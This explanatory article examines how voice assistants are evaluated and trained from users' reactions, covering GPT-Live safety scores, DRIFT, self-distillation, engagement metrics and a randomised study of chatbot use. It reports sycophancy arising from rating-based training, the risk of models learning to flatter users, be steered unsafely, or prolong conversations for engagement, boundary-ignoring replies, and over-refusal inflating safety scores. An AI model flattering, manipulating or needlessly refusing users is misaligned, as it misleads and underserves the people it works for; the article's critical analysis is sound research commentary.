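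OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts it used. With 100 user prompts per subject, the improvement on illicit behaviour would be clear, but the rise from 0.89 to 0.96 on self-harm would fall just within the margin of error. With 1,000, both improvements would be clear. OpenAI also doesn't say who or what graded the replies.

More seriously, OpenAI didn't report how often GPT-Live refuses requests unnecessarily, as it had for GPT-4o. A model that refused everything could do very well on many of these tests, so the scores alone can't show whether GPT-Live became better at judging requests or just more cautious. The scores also apply only to the July version, set up to delegate to OpenAI's own models.

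No outside group has published a replication of these tests. Other researchers could write similar synthetic prompts, but they can't use the private recordings. Savoldi and colleagues' experience suggests that a public replacement would be hard to collect. Their 52 volunteers were all researchers, and only half agreed to the release of their recordings. In a survey afterwards, 61.5 per cent were uncomfortable releasing harmful requests in their own voice.

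## What happens when users' reactions and engagement become the goal?

An AI judge can score a reply without knowing how the user reacted to it. In a real conversation the user usually does react, and the reaction may contain information that no judge has. For example, when the user with the dead phone says "I tried that", she is reporting something that happened before the call. Wu and colleagues did not use such reactions to judge Moshi's replies.

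Engineers looked for signals in users' behavior long before speech-to-speech models. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020), which deals with cascaded systems, lists signs of dissatisfaction that require no rating. Users stop the assistant, talk over it, leave halfway through, begin a sentence with "no" or "I said", use frustrated language, or rephrase a request. Speech adds tone of voice, and a company can also count ratings and minutes of use, but each of these signals has at least two possible explanations.

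| What the user does | It may mean | It may also mean |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the assistant | The assistant misheard or was wrong | The user changed her mind |
| Repeats the request | The reply missed the point | She was distracted and didn't hear it |
| Interrupts | The reply was wrong or too long | She already has what she needs |
| Sounds annoyed | The reply annoyed her | The phone annoyed her |
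| Hangs up | She gave up | The problem is solved |
| Gives a thumbs down | The reply was bad | The reply was true but unwelcome |
| Talks for longer | She finds the assistant useful | The assistant is slow to help |

Ratings are scarce, though they look like the clearest signal. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of users give them, and notes that these users often hold extreme opinions. Reactions within the conversation are much more common, so researchers keep trying to learn from them.

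### One interruption, three meanings

Suppose the assistant says "Hold the power button and volume down together for ten seconds, and then", and the user cuts in with "okay, okay". She might continue in any of these ways:

- "Okay, okay, but I tried that." The advice was wrong for her, and the assistant should suggest something else.
- "Okay, okay, just tell me the last step." The advice may be right, but the reply was too long.
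- "Okay, okay, it's on!" The advice worked, and the assistant can stop.

The first two words and their timing are the same in all three cases. If training treated every interruption as a complaint, the model would learn to avoid the reply that fixed her phone. It would also learn to finish every explanation even after the user had understood it, because preventing an interruption would count as success.

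*SpokenUS* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for simulated users, which interrupt to correct an error, to ask for clarification, or to move on once they have heard enough. For example, a simulated user says "Thank you!" as soon as the agent says "Successfully". Human raters judged 83 per cent of the interruptions appropriate in context. However, a language model inserted them into existing dialogues, so the data can't be used to estimate how often real users interrupt for each reason.

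What a user says after interrupting often shows what she wanted. In examples from Dong and colleagues, one user says "I get it, just the takeaway" and wants only the conclusion, while another asks "Sorry, sent where?" and needs the address repeated. A program that learns from reactions therefore needs to know what the user said as well as when she said it. If she says "okay, okay" and hangs up, even the full recording may not show what she wanted.

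### DRIFT: training on complaints

Two methods for text models show how training could use such reactions. DRIFT starts from WildFeedback, a collection of 88,920 conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4 had labelled the users' reactions, finding dissatisfaction in 12 per cent of the conversations and satisfaction in 5 per cent. It used criteria it had derived from conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GPT-4 still acts as a judge, but it interprets the user's reaction instead of rating the reply by its own standards.

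Wang and colleagues first trained their models on 491 cases in which a user had disliked one reply and liked a revised one. They then repeated the following steps:

1. Take a reply that displeased a user and keep it as the rejected half of a preference pair.
2. Give the current model the conversation, including the complaint, with an instruction to improve on the reply. Its new answer becomes the preferred half.
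3. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, then generate new preferred answers with the improved model.

The method relies on the old answer having gone wrong with a real user, and on the model now having a chance to avoid the same mistake. Nobody checks that the new answer is better. Unlike Kyutai's method, this one doesn't need a stronger model to write corrections.

The table gives results for two sizes of Qwen2.5. WildBench consists of difficult requests from real users. AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, and its adjusted version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

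| Test | Original | After the 491 pairs | After two rounds of DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench, 7 billion parameters | 48.7 | 49.1 | 51.7 |
| WildBench, 14 billion | 55.1 | 54.9 | 58.3 |
| AlpacaEval, 7 billion | 37.7 | 42.7 | 46.6 |
| AlpacaEval, 14 billion | 36.7 | 40.3 | 45.3 |
| Adjusted for length, 7 billion | 39.7 | 42.1 | 42.7 |
| Adjusted for length, 14 billion | 43.6 | 45.8 | 44.9 |

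The gains on WildBench come almost entirely from the two rounds of DRIFT. On AlpacaEval, the rounds added four to five points to the plain score but almost nothing to the length-adjusted score, which fell by a point for the larger model. The answers probably grew longer, which would be a drawback in a voice model.

It is also unclear how much the users' dissatisfaction contributed. Wang and colleagues used the same method on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the replies and no user had complained, and the WildBench scores still rose to 50.3 and 59.3. Leaving the complaint out of the prompt for the new answer changed the results little. In WildFeedback, the rejected replies came from ChatGPT and the preferred ones from the model being trained, so the model may have improved partly by moving away from an older system's patterns. Training on replies that nobody had complained about would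 show how much of the improvement depends on the complaints.

Wang and colleagues checked whether learning from complaints would make the model give in to people who want harmful answers. On tests of harmful requests and toxic language, models trained with DRIFT did no worse than the original models.

### Learning from the next message

DRIFT uses a complaint to mark a whole reply as bad. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026, ICML) uses the user's next message to identify which parts of the reply were at fault. The method is self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed version of itself.

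Take a model that has to answer "yes" or "no" to the question whether water is wet. It answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she had asked for yes or no only. The researchers now put her objection into the original prompt, as a future message that should guide the answer. They don't generate a new answer. Instead, they calculate how likely the same model would have been to write each token of its old answer if it had known what she would say. The advantage of token *i* is

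$$A_i = \log p(t_i \mid x, o, \text{earlier tokens}) - \log p(t_i \mid x, \text{earlier tokens})$$

where *x* is the conversation up to the reply, *o* is the user's next message and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token *tᵢ*. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Token | Probability without the objection | Probability with it | Advantage |
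|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| comma | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| "water" | 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.22 |

The model's mistake was continuing at the comma instead of stopping, and that token receives most of the blame. The word "water" receives little because the explanation had already begun. A preference pair would instead have marked the whole reply as rejected, including the correct "YES".

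If the user had changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, that message would hardly have affected the probabilities, so the model would have learned almost nothing. This is useful in real conversations, where many messages contain no information about the previous reply.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. They also trained one of the models on the same number of random conversations from WildChat, the larger collection from which WildFeedback was drawn. In the table, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and the last column covers hard problems, mainly in mathematics and coding. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for response length.

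| Model and data | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO, WildFeedback | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of these gains are modest, but they required no ratings, judge or corrected answers. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the replies in the data halved its AlpacaEval score, from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying those replies. Random conversations improved the AlpacaEval score about half as much as conversations with visible feedback did, so selecting conversations still helps.

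The method can also adapt a model to one person. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the reactions of a simulated user who liked short, casual answers for beginners. Judged by that user's preferences, the trained model beat the original in over 85 per cent of comparisons after 50 interactions and in more than 95 per cent after 200. When the researchers reversed the preferences, the model soon adapted. A larger Qwen model both played the user and judged the results, so people with less consistent tastes may be harder to learn from.

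### What only the user knows

The evidence from text models is mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether models improve when training uses the content of users' feedback, such as a request for clarification, in addition to whether it was positive or negative. Adding the content improved results on short questions written by researchers but not on WildBench's longer, more complex ones. They conclude that implicit feedback reveals a good deal about users but is a noisy training signal.

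Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, suspect that the tests are partly to blame. They inserted an error into each of 500 good answers in four ways and had two models revise the flawed answers, with and without feedback that pointed to the error. Feedback raised the share of repaired answers from 86.3 to 95.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 42.7 to 77.9 per cent for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

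In some cases, only the revision made with feedback removed the error, so the judge, a stronger Gemini model, should always have preferred that revision. It did so in 80.9 per cent of these cases for Qwen's revisions but in only 54.6 per cent for Gemini's. The errors in Gemini's cases were ones that a capable model had missed when it revised the answer by itself, and the judge tended to miss them too.

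On feedback from real conversations, the judge did even worse, preferring the repaired answer in 34 per cent of cases for Gemini and 54 per cent for Qwen. These figures are less reliable because an answer counted as repaired if an AI model found that it addressed the feedback, and a reviser who has read the feedback can pass that test more easily. People's verdicts also agreed poorly with the model's, with a kappa of 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors.

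If the finding holds for speech, Kyutai's judge would have missed many of the faults that users noticed, and a better judge of the same kind would still miss some. Users' reactions would then provide information that AI feedback can't.

A user's reaction may express a personal preference rather than point to a fault in the response. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe, then says it should be vegan. In their data, an AI model classified only 47.9 per cent of the feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A voice assistant that learned from a driver's "shorter, please" would have to avoid shortening its answers to a language learner who wants time and detail.

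### A spoken version

Nobody appears to have published a speech-to-speech model trained on the reactions of real users, though a company could train one without announcing it. The closest published work, *CharDuplex* (2026), trains a full-duplex model to stay in character while a language model plays the user. The simulated user responds to what the model says, whereas most reinforcement learning for these models uses a recording for the other side of the conversation.

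Either text method would need adapting to work with Moshi. A spoken reaction can arrive in the middle of a reply, so the program must attribute an objection only to words the user had already heard. It must also distinguish objections from acknowledgements such as "mhm". Self-distillation poses a further problem because it inserts the user's future message into a written prompt, and Moshi receives the user's words only as sound. A developer could synthesise the message as speech and play it before the reply, but Moshi would then receive an objection to something it hadn't yet said.

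A simpler first experiment would use Kyutai's timestamped transcripts, which include what users said after each reply. An AI judge could relabel the replies with the users' next words in view, and the researchers could compare the new preference pairs with the original ones. The judge couldn't tell whether users sounded annoyed or relieved, because the audio is gone.

### When pleasing the user is the reward

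All these methods assume that a satisfied user has been served well. Kleine Buening and colleagues make this assumption explicit by showing that, under idealised conditions, their method maximises the hidden reward by which the user judges a reply. A model trained this way will therefore learn to praise a user who prefers praise to criticism.

OpenAI ran into this problem with a text model. In 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that users' ratings had played a part. People may give a thumbs up to an answer because it agrees with them, so a model trained on ratings can learn to agree.

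Kleine Buening and colleagues warn of a similar risk in their own method. Users may unintentionally reward evasive or misleading answers, and some may deliberately steer an adapting model towards unsafe behaviour. The method cannot distinguish these reactions from honest corrections. Personal adaptation makes the problem harder to notice, because a model can become sycophantic with one user while behaving normally in every test.

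Engagement is a less direct measure of benefit to the user than a rating. Kyutai did not train Moshi to keep people talking, but the scale its annotators later used to score engagement shows how easily the two can be confused. To earn the top mark, Moshi had to encourage the user to continue the conversation, while very brief answers with no follow-up earned a zero. An assistant that told a user the time and then stopped would score badly, even though she got exactly what she wanted. The annotators rated helpfulness separately, which limits the problem, but a developer who trained on the engagement score alone would teach the model to prolong conversations.

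### A month of talking to ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that bears on whether longer conversations harm people. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Prompts made the neutral voice more professional and the engaging voice more responsive and expressive, in both how it sounded and what it said.

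Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences). The table compares the voice groups with the text group at the end of the study, adjusted for participants' starting scores and daily time using the chatbot. Negative numbers mean the voice group did better.

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
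|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |

For the same amount of use, people in both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, by small but statistically significant margins. This contradicts the natural suspicion that a warm, human-sounding voice is more habit-forming than text.

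Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, reported more problematic use, and spent less time with other people. The apparent advantages of voice also shrank as daily use rose. Among heavy users, those with the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than those who used text.

The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so the study can't show that long conversations cause loneliness. Loneliness may instead lead people to talk to a chatbot for longer. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study also can't separate the chatbot's effect from the season's. Loneliness fell a little on average over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people, but both might have fallen without the chatbot.

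Adjusting for time is also a problem because any harm from an engaging design may come from longer use, which a comparison at equal time leaves out. The engaging voice led people to spend 42 per cent more time with the chatbot than text did. The unadjusted difference between the groups is more useful to a developer, since people who get the more engaging product will also use it for longer.

Fang and colleagues also used an AI classifier to find messages in which the chatbot ignored the user's boundaries, for instance by failing to notice that someone was uncomfortable. It flagged 3.2 per cent of messages in text conversations and 14.2 per cent in conversations with the engaging voice. The researchers suggest that the voice may have cut users off before they could finish their thoughts. If so, better timing might remove some of the problem. The study predates GPT-Live and lasted only a month.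 Most participants used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, far less than people who take it on long walks.

### Emotional reliance in GPT-Live

OpenAI has since scored its voice models on whether their replies discourage unhealthy dependence. As with its other safety scores, it used difficult prompts from user recordings and synthetic speech, and higher scores mean safer replies.

| | User prompts: old model | User prompts: new model | Synthetic prompts: old model | Synthetic prompts: new model |
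|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| GPT-Live-1 mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

OpenAI says the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 is not statistically significant, so GPT-Live-1 may be no worse than its predecessor on real prompts. But there is no sign of the large improvement that the synthetic prompts suggest. Emotional reliance was also the only one of the six subjects in the user test on which GPT-Live-1 scored lower than the old model, even though the choice of prompts favoured the new one. It was GPT-Live-1's lowest-scoring subject.

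The two tests may disagree because real conversations are longer and more ambiguous than synthetic ones, which probably matters more for emotional reliance than for most subjects. A synthetic user may say outright that she needs nobody but ChatGPT, while a real user may only mention, over several evenings, that she has cancelled plans with friends. Every reply to the real user might be acceptable on its own, and scoring replies individually would then reveal no problem.

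These scores assess what the model says, not whether people become dependent on it. Measuring dependence would require questionnaires like those in the randomised study.

### The case for an engaging listener

Removing everything that keeps people talking would be a mistake, because an assistant that never asks questions, reacts or encourages the user will often solve the wrong problem. If a user's phone is dead, asking whether anything shows on the screen prolongs the conversation, but it is also the quickest way to find the fault. Someone describing a medical worry may leave out the important symptom if the listener seems bored.

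The randomised study gives this argument some support. The neutral voice was the least empathetic of the three versions, responding with empathy in 28.5 per cent of its messages, compared with 42.7 per cent for the engaging voice and 47.4 per cent for text. Among heavy users, it was also associated with the worst results, so a colder assistant is not necessarily safer. Fang and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should be able to deal with emotions without promoting dependence or replacing other people.

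But a program can easily sound attentive without understanding the speaker. *Alexa as an Active Listener* (2022) tested whether people would reveal more about themselves if Amazon's assistant said "hm", "yeah", "go on" or "I see" after pauses in their answers to four questions. The program could not detect or understand what they said, and it chose among these phrases more or less at random. A model trained to sound attentive could likewise draw out personal details without using them to help the user.

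### Telling engagement from benefit

Minutes of use can't distinguish helpful engagement from unhelpful engagement. In a six-minute conversation, the assistant may have patiently found the fault in a user's phone, or it may have taken six minutes to do what should have taken two. A developer would need measures that differ between the two kinds of engagement.

| What to measure | If engagement helps | If it only prolongs use |
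|---|---|---|
| Whether the problem is solved a day later | More problems stay solved | Users return with the same problem |
| What the assistant does once the request is met | It lets the conversation end | It keeps adding questions |
| Ratings straight after the call and a week later | They stay about the same | The later ratings are lower |
| Time with friends and family | No decline | It falls as use rises |
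| How users feel when the service is unavailable | Mild inconvenience | Distress |

The first three measures concern single conversations, so a company could collect them within days. The other two, which correspond to parts of the questionnaires that Fang and colleagues used, take weeks or months. None of the five works well alone. A user may give a lower rating a week later only because the phone broke again, or may see less of their friends because they have a new baby.

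A fair test would randomly give people one of two versions of the same model, for example with and without a reward for follow-up questions, and compare everyone in each group regardless of how long they talked. A third group without a voice assistant would show what would have happened anyway. The heaviest users need a separate analysis because dependence is most likely to show up among them, and averages can hide it. In the randomised study, the average was 5.3 minutes a day, but one person averaged 27.7.

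Developers could also build the distinction into the reward. A follow-up question could earn credit while the user's request is still open and lose it once the request has been met. If the user says "okay, okay, it's on!", the best reply is short, and a reward for engagement should not penalize the assistant for letting the conversation end.
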